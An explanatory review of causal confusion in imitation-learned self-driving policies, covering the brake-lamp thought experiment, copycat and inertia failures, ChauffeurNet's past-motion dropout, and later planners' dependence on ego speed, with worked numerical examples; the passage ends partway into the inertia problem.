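# Causal confusion in self-driving: published cases of driving policies that learned the wrong cue

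## How a policy trained on recorded driving can learn the wrong cue

Causal confusion is a fault in some self-driving systems that learn by imitation. These systems learn from recordings to predict what an expert driver would do, and the fault occurs when their predictions rely on something that accompanied the driver's actions but did not cause them. For example, a car may stop at a painted crossing whether or not anyone is walking there, because the recorded drivers usually stopped at crossings. The fault goes unnoticed as long as crossings and pedestrians appear together. It becomes apparent when, for example, the car reaches an empty crossing or meets a pedestrian on a road where the recorded drivers seldom met one.

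Engineers call the learned function a policy. It takes in sensor readings and the car's own state, such as its speed, and outputs a driving action or a planned path. The expert it imitates may be a human driver or a rule-based program. Conventional self-driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a route, and programmers usually write the planning rules by hand. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) survey the alternative, a single trainable program that turns raw sensor data into a plan. They trace this approach back to ALVINN, a small neural network from 1988 that turned a camera image and a laser range reading into a steering command.

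### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning. Engineers cut the recordings into pairs, each holding what the sensors registered at one moment (s) and what the expert did at that moment (a). They choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows with the gap between the policy's output and the expert's action. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π so as to make the average loss over the recordings as small as possible:

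minimise over θ the average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

If the output is a choice between braking and not braking, ℓ can count wrong answers. If it is a path, ℓ can measure the distance between the planned path and the one the expert drove.

The formula does not include the reason the expert braked, so the policy can learn to use any cue that lowers the average error. A cue is any feature of the input that the policy uses to choose its action, whether or not that feature caused the expert's action. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a non-causal cue and gives the right answer on the training data but the wrong one elsewhere.

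Behaviour cloning takes few resources and spares engineers from having to define good driving. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call it the dominant way of learning from logged demonstrations, and *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) says that end-to-end driving systems are still predominantly trained by imitation learning.

### What changes when the policy drives

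Supervised learning normally assumes that the cases a model meets in use resemble its training data. Unlike a program that labels photographs, a driving policy influences which images it receives next. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from slightly too far left, a view that the expert's recordings may hardly contain. The difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets on its own is called distribution shift, and many papers call this kind covariate shift.

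*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Over T decisions in those situations, it would make Tε mistakes on average. When the policy drives, it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert, because one early mistake may carry the car into situations that the recordings lack, where it errs again. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, Tε is 0.1 mistakes and T²ε is 10. The larger figure is a worst case, but some problems reach it.

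Foster and colleagues proved that cloning's error grows only linearly with T if the loss is logarithmic, the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Their main analysis also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly. This is a strong assumption for a driving policy, because the expert may have known things that the sensors do not detect.

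Distribution shift matters for testing too. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the policy a recorded drive and compare its plan with what the expert did, without carrying out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the car, so its actions determine its next input. Most closed-loop research uses simulators, most often CARLA, which is open source.

Open-loop tests are easier to run and, according to *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), remain common, but their results are a poor predictor of how a model drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how they drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison in CARLA with more towns and more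 measures of driving, and found an even weaker correlation between open-loop results and driving performance than earlier studies had reported.

An open-loop test can miss a wrong cue because the cue appears in the recording with the same correlations as in training. For example, a policy that predicts the expert's next action from the expert's current speed still receives the expert's speed throughout the test. The cue loses its connection with good driving only when the policy controls the speed itself.

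### The brake light

The term "causal confusion" and the standard account of the problem come from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper opens with two imaginary driving policies that have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings. Model A receives a camera image showing the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator lamp that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both models reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the lamp is on.

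This is a thought experiment, which De Haan and colleagues illustrate with a schematic figure. It involved no car or measurements, but it explains the mechanism well, and some arithmetic shows why a model could learn to rely on the lamp. Suppose that a stop lasts three seconds, the camera records ten frames a second, and the lamp appears one frame after the driver starts braking. The lamp is then lit in 29 of the 30 frames in which the driver brakes. The rule "brake if the lamp is on" is wrong only on the first frame and on the frame just after the driver releases the brake, which is a tiny error rate over a long recording. But the decision to brake has to be made on that first frame. When model A drives, the lamp lights only after A brakes, and A brakes only if the lamp is lit, so A never starts braking.

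De Haan and colleagues also call causal confusion "causal misidentification" and define it as cases where "cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions". The policy must rely on something other than what moved the expert, and must fail for that reason. A policy that drives badly because its camera is poor, or because it has seen too little snow, does not qualify. They also name a symptom, which is that the policy performs worse when given more information, as model A did with a dashboard added to everything model B had.

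### The causal graph

A small causal diagram underlies the example. At time t the policy observes a state X, which de Haan and colleagues divide into factors X₁, X₂ and so on, such as a pedestrian's position, the colour of a traffic light and the lamp on the dashboard. Some of these factors cause the expert's action A, and the rest are nuisance variables, which the expert ignores. The learner isn't told which factors are causes, and with n factors there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.

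A nuisance variable can be correlated with the expert's next action, though neither causes the other, because the previous state and action influence both. When the expert brakes for a pedestrian, the braking lights the lamp, and the pedestrian, still in the road a moment later, makes the expert keep braking. The lamp and the continued braking therefore appear together in the recordings, so even a learner with enough data to discard unrelated variables may keep the lamp as a cue. Statisticians call a common cause, here the previous state and action, a confounder. Confounders are common in driving because most of what a driver does at one moment continues what he did the moment before.

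Recordings show what the expert did in a given state, but not whether the state caused the action. In causal notation, p(A | X) is the probability of the expert's action A among recorded moments in which the state was X, while p(A | do(X)) is the probability of A if someone sets the state to X, overriding whatever normally determines it. For example, in recorded frames with the lamp lit, the expert is nearly always braking. But if a mechanic wired the lamp to a switch and turned it on while the road was clear, the expert would keep driving, because the lamp has no effect on the expert's actions.

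Once a policy is driving, its own actions determine what it will observe, instead of the expert's, so it needs the interventional probability. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that predicts all such probabilities correctly must have the right causal graph. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) uses the same idea as a training goal, which is to predict what the expert would do if someone put him into a given state.

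*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to illustrate a related error and distinguishes it from confounding in the recordings. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings an opened box always contains the prize. An imitator without that knowledge can only pick at random. If it treats its own pick as the expert's, it computes a probability of 1 that its box contains the prize, when the correct probability is still one half. An expert's braking is good evidence of a reason to brake, but a driving policy would make the same mistake if it treated its own braking as such evidence.

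In Ortega and colleagues' analysis, the error disappears if the imitator can observe everything the expert acted on. The main objection to the causal account rests on this point. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the supposed confounder Z is fully observed in the set-ups de Haan and colleagues studied. When nothing is hidden, p(A | do(X)) equals p(A | X), and a policy cloned from unlimited and sufficiently varied data would choose the right actions. They attribute the error to limited data, or to a model that cannot represent the expert, and argue that a feedback loop then enlarges it. For example, after a car brakes once by mistake, its policy receives that braking as part of its recent history and brakes again.

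The objection is partly right in the case of the lamp. The recordings contain moments when the lamp is lit and the expert has just stopped braking because the road has cleared. With enough of those moments, a learner could work out that the lamp adds no information once the pedestrian is accounted for. But each stop has only one such frame, against dozens in which the lamp correctly predicts the expert's action, and some combinations (a lit lamp on an open road with no braking before it) never occur. A finite data set therefore gives the learner very little evidence for choosing between the lamp and the pedestrian. The dispute matters mostly for the remedy. De Haan and colleagues intervene to find the true causes, while Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to measure the shift and correct for it. Both sides accept that policies learn to rely on cues like this and then drive badly.

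### Experiments with an added cue

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added a misleading cue to each of five standard control problems. MountainCar is a toy problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Pong, Enduro and UpNDown are Atari video games. The expert in each was a program trained by reinforcement learning.

They then trained pairs of policies with identical neural networks on the same demonstrations. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added this action to the input as an extra number without indicating its position, and gave the other policy random noise in its place. In the Atari games, they showed it as a small symbol over the picture. The previous action stands in for the brake lamp because both show what the expert has just done.

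Every policy had near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the policies were in control, those without the extra cue approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did.

The most telling result came from Pong, where the policy that received the previous action had a lower validation loss than the one that did not, but earned a lower reward when it played. An engineer who chose between them using held-out data, as is normal, would have picked the worse policy.

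The MountainCar data also show why further statistical analysis of the recordings does not help. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carries about the expert's action. The two real causes scored 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the planted cue scored 0.654, well above one of the causes. They then tried a standard test from causal discovery, which measures how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs scored below 0.03 bits, so the test would have wrongly ruled out both real causes along with the planted cue. The test fails because the car's previous state almost completely determines its present one, so the present state adds almost no information. The same is true of much of driving, which is why the argument favors interventions over more sophisticated statistics.

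These results show the effect clearly, but *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that they come from toy problems with a cue that the experimenters planted. Chen and colleagues object that much of the later work on the problem also relies on modified environments. Spencer and colleagues add that plain cloning does very well on common control benchmarks, provided nobody restricts the model.

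A policy can also learn a wrong cue that nobody planted. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that a policy cloned on Pong relied on the score displayed on the screen, which is part of the game itself. This result comes from a video game, so showing whether policies do the same in traffic requires evidence from driving.

### A crossing and an imperfect detector

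In all these cases, the policy had access to the true cause, and a better learner could have used it. But on the road, the policy often sees less clearly than the expert did. The following example uses invented numbers to show what cloning does in that situation.

A car approaches a painted crossing. The expert driver sees every pedestrian and stops if and only if one is there. The policy has a detector that misses 15% of pedestrians and gives a false alarm at 5% of empty crossings. It is trained on 1,000 recorded approaches, all on either a busy road, where a pedestrian is present 900 times, or a quiet one, where a pedestrian is present 20 times.

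| | Busy road | Quiet road |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, pedestrian present (expert stops) | 765 | 17 |
| Detection, crossing empty (expert drives on) | 5 | 49 |
| No detection, pedestrian present (expert stops) | 135 | 3 |
| No detection, crossing empty (expert drives on) | 95 | 931 |
| Expert stopped, given a detection | 99% | 26% |
| Expert stopped, given no detection | 59% | 0.3% |

On the busy road, the expert stopped in 135 of the 230 approaches without a detection, so the best guess is that the expert will stop even when the detector finds nobody. On the quiet road, the expert stopped in only 17 of the 66 approaches with a detection, so the best guess is that the expert will drive on even when the detector finds somebody.

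So the same learning rule makes the policy stop needlessly on the busy road and fail to stop when it should on the quiet one. In both cases the policy ignores the detector and acts on the kind of place it is in. Doing so matches the expert more often, which is what cloning rewards. On the busy road, always stopping disagrees with the expert in 100 of 1,000 cases, while obeying the detector disagrees in 140. On the quiet road, never stopping disagrees in 20 of 1,000 cases and obeying the detector in 52, so a policy that never stops for anyone would score 98% on held-out recordings from that road.

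With these error rates, the policy follows the detector when pedestrians are present at between about 5.6% and 86.4% of approaches. A better detector widens that range.

If the two policies swap roads, the one trained on the busy road stops at all 980 empty crossings on the quiet road, and the one trained on the quiet road drives on at all 900 occupied crossings on the busy road. A policy that simply obeyed the detector would have made far fewer errors, 52 on the quiet road and 140 on the busy one, although it looked worse than each trained policy on the recordings from that policy's own road.

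More recordings from the same road would not help, since ten million approaches in the same proportions would give the same percentages. The pedestrian is a hidden cause of both the detector's reading and the expert's stop. Ortega and colleagues show mathematically that when a cause is hidden, the predicted action is the expert's action averaged over the possible causes, weighted by how often each occurs. Spencer and colleagues accept the causal explanation for this case, agreeing that cloning can fail even on unlimited data when there is an unobserved confounder.

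The policy's behavior also depends on the loss, which in the example counts wrong answers. A policy that outputs a braking force and trains on squared error would instead settle on the average, about 59% of full braking in one doubtful case and 26% in the other. Neither loss weighs errors by their consequences, so plain cloning counts a missed stop and an unnecessary one each as one disagreement with the expert. A careful driver who thought there was a one-in-four chance of a person on the crossing would brake, because hitting someone is much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

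## Policies that copy the car's own past motion

A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, or a pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van. Engineers therefore often give a driving policy several recent frames, a record of the car's recent positions, or its current speed. These inputs also reveal what the expert driver was just doing, which usually predicts the driver's next action very well. A policy can get a very low training error by working out the driver's last action and repeating it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* named this the copycat problem and described it as the most frequent form of causal confusion.

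### How a policy recovers the last action

A policy can copy the expert driver's pedal use without receiving the pedal positions as input. Suppose the policy receives the car's position every tenth of a second. At a steady 50 km/h, successive positions are 1.39 metres apart. If the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, each gap is 3 centimetres shorter than the one before. Two positions therefore give the speed, and a third shows whether the driver was braking. Camera frames contain the same information less directly, because how far lane markings and parked cars shift between images depends on the car's speed.

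The current speed alone gives the policy less information, but it may be enough. In most recorded moments when a car was travelling at 50 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit, the driver was about to continue at that speed. If the policy also receives the acceleration and steering angle, it can infer the last action almost directly. Many planners output a path instead of pedal commands, and they copy by extending the car's present motion. At 50 km/h, the path would extend about 42 metres ahead over the next three seconds.

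### Why copying scores so well

Suppose a recording has 1,000 time steps and the expert changes action at 20 of them. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is right 98% of the time. It is wrong at the 20 steps where the action changes, which include every step at which the expert starts to brake. One step later the expert is already braking, so repeating the previous action is correct again.

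Now compare a policy that ignores past motion and responds to the road, but misreads it in 3% of steps. It scores 97%, so training favours the copier. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turn this into a general condition. Let ε be the fraction of steps at which copying fails, counting each failure as an error of 1, and let E be the training error of the policy that would drive best. Cloning prefers the copier if

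E > ε

They concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some third policy might drive better than the copier and have a lower error. But it does explain why noisy demonstrations and complicated images encourage copying, because both raise E. A higher sampling rate also favors copying. At ten steps a second, 2% means one change every five seconds. If engineers sampled the same drive thirty times a second, the share would fall to about 0.7%, and copying would score even better.

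In closed loop, the last action is the policy's own. A policy that only copies its last action will keep holding its speed, because no expert brakes and gives it a new action to copy. An open-loop test counts each missed braking as one wrong step, but on the road the first miss can cause a collision. Once stopped, a policy that only copies never restarts, which is called the inertia problem. A trained policy may combine copying with some response to the camera image, in which case the car may brake late rather than not at all.

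### Better predictions and worse driving

According to Wen and colleagues, researchers had been reporting for more than 15 years that cloned policies sometimes get worse when they are given information about the past. The clearest comparison in driving comes from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They worked in Grand Theft Auto V, a video game with realistic streets, and used the game's navigation system as the expert. They collected 2.5 million frames from 1,000 random routes and trained policies to choose among nine actions, each combining a direction (left, straight or right) with a speed (fast, slow or stop).

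Each policy received the front camera image and an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which software had produced from that image. Some versions of the drawing also showed the car's own past positions. Wang and colleagues tried the drawing in two orientations, with either the car's direction of travel or north at the top. Each policy then made ten runs of about ten minutes of game time at each of eight locations absent from the training data. If the car stood still for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

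| Top of the drawing | Past positions | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

Perplexity in this paper is the average negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave the expert's action, so lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, 0.989 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% and 0.834 to 43%. The policy with past positions was therefore clearly better at predicting the expert. But when it drove, it went little more than half as far between interventions as the other policy and had nearly twice as many collisions.

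The results varied a lot, so the exact ratio between the collision figures for the first pair (3.38 ± 2.55 and 6.49 ± 5.72) deserves little weight. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because all three driving measures got worse in both orientations. Adding a street map to the drawing also worsened most of the driving figures, but it did not improve the predictions. Only adding the past positions led to better predictions and worse driving, as copying would.

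Wang and colleagues blamed cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the first pair of results and interpreted them as strong evidence of causal misidentification in realistic driving. The pattern is consistent with that interpretation, although neither paper measured whether the policy was repeating its own actions. Wang and colleagues also added noise to the expert's actions every 30 seconds so that the training data would include recoveries from disturbances, but this evidently did not solve the problem.

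### ChauffeurNet and the stop sign

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) designed a policy with this problem in mind and put it in a real car. They trained it on recordings of real expert driving, leaving out highway driving and segments in which the car stood still for a long time. The dataset had 30 million examples according to the abstract and about 26 million according to the data section, and the paper equates both figures with about 60 days of continuous driving.

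ChauffeurNet receives an overhead view of the scene drawn by software, rather than camera images. The view shows the road map, the speed limits, the intended route, and the positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights, which come from a separate perception system. Another input is a trail of dots showing where the car has been over the past eight seconds. The network outputs ten points that describe the car's path over the next two seconds, and a conventional controller turns this path into steering and acceleration.

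ChauffeurNet could learn the wrong cue from the trail of dots showing the car's past positions. In the recordings, an expert approaching a stop sign slows down, so the dots move closer together before the car stops. The network could learn to stop only when the trail already shows the car slowing. When ChauffeurNet is driving, the trail records its own motion, so if it had learned this, it would never start slowing and would drive past the sign. The paper presents this well-known example only as something a network "may learn" and reports no measurement of it.

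To discourage the shortcut, Bansal and colleagues used a method they called past motion dropout. They erased the trail from half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. In those examples, the network had to predict the stop from something else in the scene, such as the sign. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018), a company article about the project, likewise describes the method's purpose as preventing the network from simply extrapolating its past motion.

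The experiments do not show how much the dropout helped, because all five models in the comparison used it. The researchers tested each situation in 20 simulated scenarios. The simplest model, plain behaviour cloning with the dropout, handled stop signs, red lights and lane following well, but often failed in unusual situations. When it started off-centre on the approach to a curve, it never recovered, while the final model always did. With a parked car in the way, the simplest model hit the car in about half of the scenarios and sometimes got stuck behind it, while the final model hit it in 10%.

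Other changes account for those improvements. The researchers created extra examples by shifting the car up to half a metre and turning it up to 60 degrees in the middle of a recorded path, then fitting a path back to the original route. They added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In the final model, they also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples. These measures mainly teach the policy to recover from its mistakes and avoid bad outcomes, so their success is weak evidence about copying.

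A removal test addresses the stop-sign worry more directly. The researchers ran the final model in 20 simulated scenarios with and without a stop sign in the drawing, and in another 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them. If the model had stopped only in response to its own deceleration, it would have failed at the signs. The test is good evidence that the model responded to stop signs and other vehicles in simulation, but it cannot show whether the dropout was responsible.

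The final model then drove a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on Waymo's private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. Waymo did not present it as a replacement for the planner in its cars, which at the time combined machine learning with explicit reasoning. The open-loop results would have misled anyone choosing between models, because the simplest model predicted the expert's path more accurately on 10,000 recorded examples than the final model, which drove far better.

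### How to measure copying

ChauffeurNet received the trail of the car's past positions as a separate input, so it was easy to erase. In a stack of camera frames, the same pixels show both the car's own motion and the movement of everyone else. *Fighting Copycat Agents* studied this kind of mixing in six simulated robot tasks, none of which involved driving. The policies received joint positions from two successive moments and had to infer velocities from them.

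The paper also introduced a way to measure copying. The researchers trained a small, separate network to predict the next action from only the previous nine actions, once on the expert's actions and once on the cloned policy's. If the policy copies, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's.

The cloned policies were easier to predict than the experts in all six tasks. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the mean squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. For a simulated humanoid, it was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. The clones with the largest drop in error relative to their expert also tended to earn the lowest share of the expert's reward.

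A low error on this test isn't enough to prove copying, because a policy that averages over uncertain choices would also act more smoothly than its expert. But the paper describes behaviour that closely fits copying, including a two-legged walker that fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

Wen and colleagues looked for this copying in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone, then compared its errors with those of a driving policy that received past frames. Along a recorded drive, the two sets of errors rose and fell together. This test is closer to the problem on the road, but moments when the driver changes action are probably hard for any policy to predict, so the errors could coincide even without copying.

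### Why engineers do not simply remove the past

The obvious remedy is to train on single frames, which contain little information about the previous action. The main objection is that a policy needs some of the information in earlier frames. A single frame doesn't show whether the car ahead is pulling away or braking, and a pedestrian who is now hidden may be visible only in an earlier frame.

The robot experiments support this reply. Adding history improved plain cloning in five of the six tasks, even though those policies also showed signs of copying. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the reward rose from −38 to 820, while the expert earned 1,336. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that histories contain information valuable for driving, and Wang and colleagues expected past positions to be very useful for planning or reinforcement learning, even though they made cloning worse.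 The aim is therefore to keep the information about the road in the history while making it harder for the policy to exploit the expert's previous action.

### Four attempts to block the shortcut

*Fighting Copycat Agents* used an adversary to remove information about the expert's previous action from the policy's internal features. The adversary is a second network trained to recover that action from the features, and the policy learns to predict the expert's next action while making the adversary fail. Removing all information about the previous action would make the policy worse, because the previous action and the correct next one are usually almost the same. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so removing information that the two actions share doesn't make its task harder. The full method also limits how much information the features can carry.

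The method performed best, or tied for best, among those that used only recordings. For the two-legged walker, the reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. For Hopper, it rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A Hopper policy trained with the adversary but without the limit on information earned more than twice the plain clone's reward, even though its prediction error on test data was more than ten times as high. A version of ChauffeurNet's dropout, applied to past observations, did worse than plain cloning with history in five of the six tasks. The paper describes its gains on images as "not significant yet", which is a serious limitation for driving from cameras.

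Wen and colleagues' keyframe method instead changes the weight of the training examples. They first train the copier, which receives only past actions, and note where it fails. It usually fails when something outside the car made the expert act, such as a light turning green. They then give those moments more weight when training the real policy. The preparation took less than 15 minutes even on their largest dataset and adds no computation when the policy drives.

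The earlier example shows why this can work. If each of the 20 changes counts five times as much as an ordinary step, the copier's weighted error rises from 2% to 100/1,080, or about 9%. A policy that responds to the road and makes its errors evenly still has an error of 3%, so training now favors it. That advantage shrinks if the road-responsive policy's errors also cluster at the changes.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on three robot tasks with camera images and in CARLA. For CARLA, they used a 100-hour dataset from a rule-based expert and the benchmark setting with the heaviest traffic. They report that the method consistently improved on all the other methods in the robot tasks and that, in CARLA, it effectively cloned the expert from frame histories, which had long been difficult.

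Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, changed the network itself. They split it in two. One part, the memory module, receives the past frames and learns to predict how the expert's action changes, while the other receives the current frame and chooses the action, with help from the memory module's features. If a_t is the expert's action at time t, the memory module predicts

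r_t = a_t − a_{t−1}

During steady cruising, r_t is zero whatever the speed, so knowing the previous action contributes little to this prediction. Evidence that the action is about to change, such as a pedestrian entering the road, is more useful. The module's features may still contain some information about the previous action, but Chuang and colleagues report that the method removes enough to resolve most of the copying in visual tasks. They also report better results than earlier methods in CARLA and in robot simulations.

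The fourth approach, priming, makes a different shortcut easier to learn. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) add a small module that roughly estimates the action from the latest frame alone. They train it together with the main network, which receives the estimate along with the full history. The main network could still learn to copy the car's past motion, but the estimate gives it an easy way to reach a low training error using the current view. The researchers argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions of their inputs, and that a ready-made estimate makes the desired function simpler.

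To illustrate the idea, the researchers trained a network on points from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with x between 0 and 1, where it looks much like 1.5x⁴ + 2x. They then tested it with x between 1 and 2. With x⁵ as an extra input, the network stayed close to the correct curve, with an error of 0.243. With x⁴ instead, it followed the wrong curve, with an error of 9.062, even though the training data was the same. A hint can therefore push a network towards either the right or the wrong answer. In driving, the hint relies on the latest frame usually containing what matters, and the main network has to find the exceptions in the history. The paper reports that priming worked significantly better than several existing methods in CARLA.

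These results come from simulators. Chuang and colleagues also withheld the car's speed from every policy in their CARLA comparison, as the earlier keyframe work had done. This made past frames more important and kept the test focused on copying from images. Planners for real cars usually receive the speed directly, and a policy can use speed as a shortcut too.

### Shortcuts from speed, acceleration and steering

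Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, tested which information about its own car a planner should receive. Their planner, PlanTF, uses object positions and a detailed map instead of camera images. They trained it on nuPlan, which has 1,300 hours of real driving from four cities and a closed-loop simulator. One test set had 280 randomly chosen 15-second scenarios from 14 types. The table gives scores out of 100. In the closed-loop runs, other road users replay their recorded movements.

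| Information about the planner's own car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Past motion (the better of two versions) | 90.28 | 61.02 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 |
| Position, heading and speed | 86.42 | 81.32 |
| The same, plus acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 |
| The same, plus steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 |
| All of these, with random omission in training | 87.07 | 86.48 |

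The planner had its best open-loop score and its worst closed-loop score when its input included the car's past motion. Compared with using position and heading alone, the open-loop score was 9 points higher and the closed-loop score was 25 points lower. Even without past motion, adding the current speed lowered the closed-loop score by more than 4 points.

Cheng and colleagues looked at one left turn to see why. They changed only the steering angle in the planner's input, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, and the planned path ran off the road. A planner should take some account of the steering angle, because the wheels cannot turn instantly, but it should still plan to stay on the road. The researchers hypothesize that a false correlation is the cause, but one scene is not enough to tell how common the fault is.

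Their remedy resembles ChauffeurNet's dropout. During training they randomly hid the speed, acceleration and steering angle, but always kept the position and heading. Their experiment does include a comparison without the dropout. With all the inputs available, dropout raised the closed-loop score by about 3 points. In a harder set of scenarios, chosen because a leading rule-based planner did badly in them, it raised the score by about 5 points.

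The planner with only position and heading is a poor final design, despite its strong driving score. Cheng and colleagues call its input fundamentally ambiguous, since the same scene requires different plans at 10 and 50 km/h. The planner with random omission could use the speed and still drove slightly better in the random scenarios. On the harder set, with simulated traffic that reacted to the car, it scored 61.70, while the planner with only position and heading scored 63.14.

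The experiments also help distinguish copying from ordinary distribution shift. Shifting the car's starting position during training, and recentring the scene on the shifted car, raised the position-and-heading planner's closed-loop score from 71.86 to 85.99. Similar changes barely affected the planner with past motion, whose score went from 65.84 to 65.14. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its main problem was extrapolating from its own history, which practice at recovering from small errors does not correct.

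More recent camera-based planners have a similar dependence. Tang, Feng and colleagues presented a planner called AdaptiveAD in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (AAAI 2026). They contrast "driving by sight", in which the scene determines the plan, with a tendency to "drive by inertia", in which the plan mostly continues the car's present motion. They attribute this tendency to a common design that mixes the car's speed and other ego state into the scene representation early, so the planning module can rely on ego state and bypass the harder work of interpreting the scene.

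AdaptiveAD has one branch that represents the scene without the ego state and another that plans mainly from the car's motion. A further module combines the two according to the scene. Tang and colleagues tested the design by giving false speeds to AdaptiveAD and to VAD, an earlier planner on which they based much of their set-up. The path errors in the table are average distances from the expert's path in nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving. The success rates come from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA.

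| Speed given to the planner | VAD path error | AdaptiveAD path error | VAD success rate | AdaptiveAD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 16.91% | 19.23% |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 13.18% | 16.44% |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 7.27% | 9.54% |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 3.45% | 5.82% |
| 100 metres per second | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 0% | 0% |

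AdaptiveAD matched or beat VAD in every row, but it still depended heavily on speed. A false speed of zero multiplied its path error by 8.7 and VAD's by 9.1. In the closed-loop test, AdaptiveAD kept 30% of its original success rate and VAD kept 20%. Their path errors differed most clearly at 100 metres per second (360 km/h), a speed that other software could easily reject as a sensor fault.

Even a planner that responds perfectly to the scene should change its plan when given a false speed, because it uses the current speed to work out how far the car will travel in three seconds. A large error in this test therefore shows that the planner uses speed. Showing that the planner relies on a harmful shortcut requires more evidence, such as a failure to slow for something visible in the road.

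### Evidence that a policy cruised into danger

This fault is often described as a policy keeping its speed in an emergency because experts usually cruise. The closest primary source for that description is a drawing in Chuang and colleagues' paper, in which a car meets a pedestrian crossing the road. The expert brakes as soon as the pedestrian comes into view, while the copycat policy repeats its previous action and moves forward. The drawing is captioned as an illustrative example, so it is not a measured case.

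Chuang and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues and the keyframe paper as earlier confirmation of similar failures. Wang and colleagues measured more collisions when the policy received past positions, but they did not report how many happened because the car held its speed. The keyframe paper's example is the opposite case, a car that fails to start at a green light.

Tang and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a fast car that must avoid a sudden obstacle, and write that a policy driving by inertia would be prone to plan a fatal path. Their paper shows one scene in which a baseline planner's path leads into a stopped vehicle. They say the planner was "likely" relying too much on its expectation of forward motion, but they do not report rerunning the scene with a different speed, which would have tested this explanation.

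## Policies that stay stopped when they should restart

A recording of a car waiting at a red light contains hundreds of nearly identical frames of the car standing still and only a handful of it setting off. A policy cloned from such recordings may stop correctly at the light and then stay stopped after it turns green. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues called this the inertia problem and measured how often it happened in the CARLA simulator in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019).

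A hypothetical example shows how strong the misleading correlation can be. Suppose the expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds, the recorder stores ten frames a second, and the speed reading stays near zero for half a second after the expert presses the throttle. The recording then has 305 frames with a speed near zero, and the expert uses no throttle in 300 of them. The rule "if the car is stopped, stay stopped" is right in 98% of these frames and wrong in the five where the expert presses the throttle to restart.

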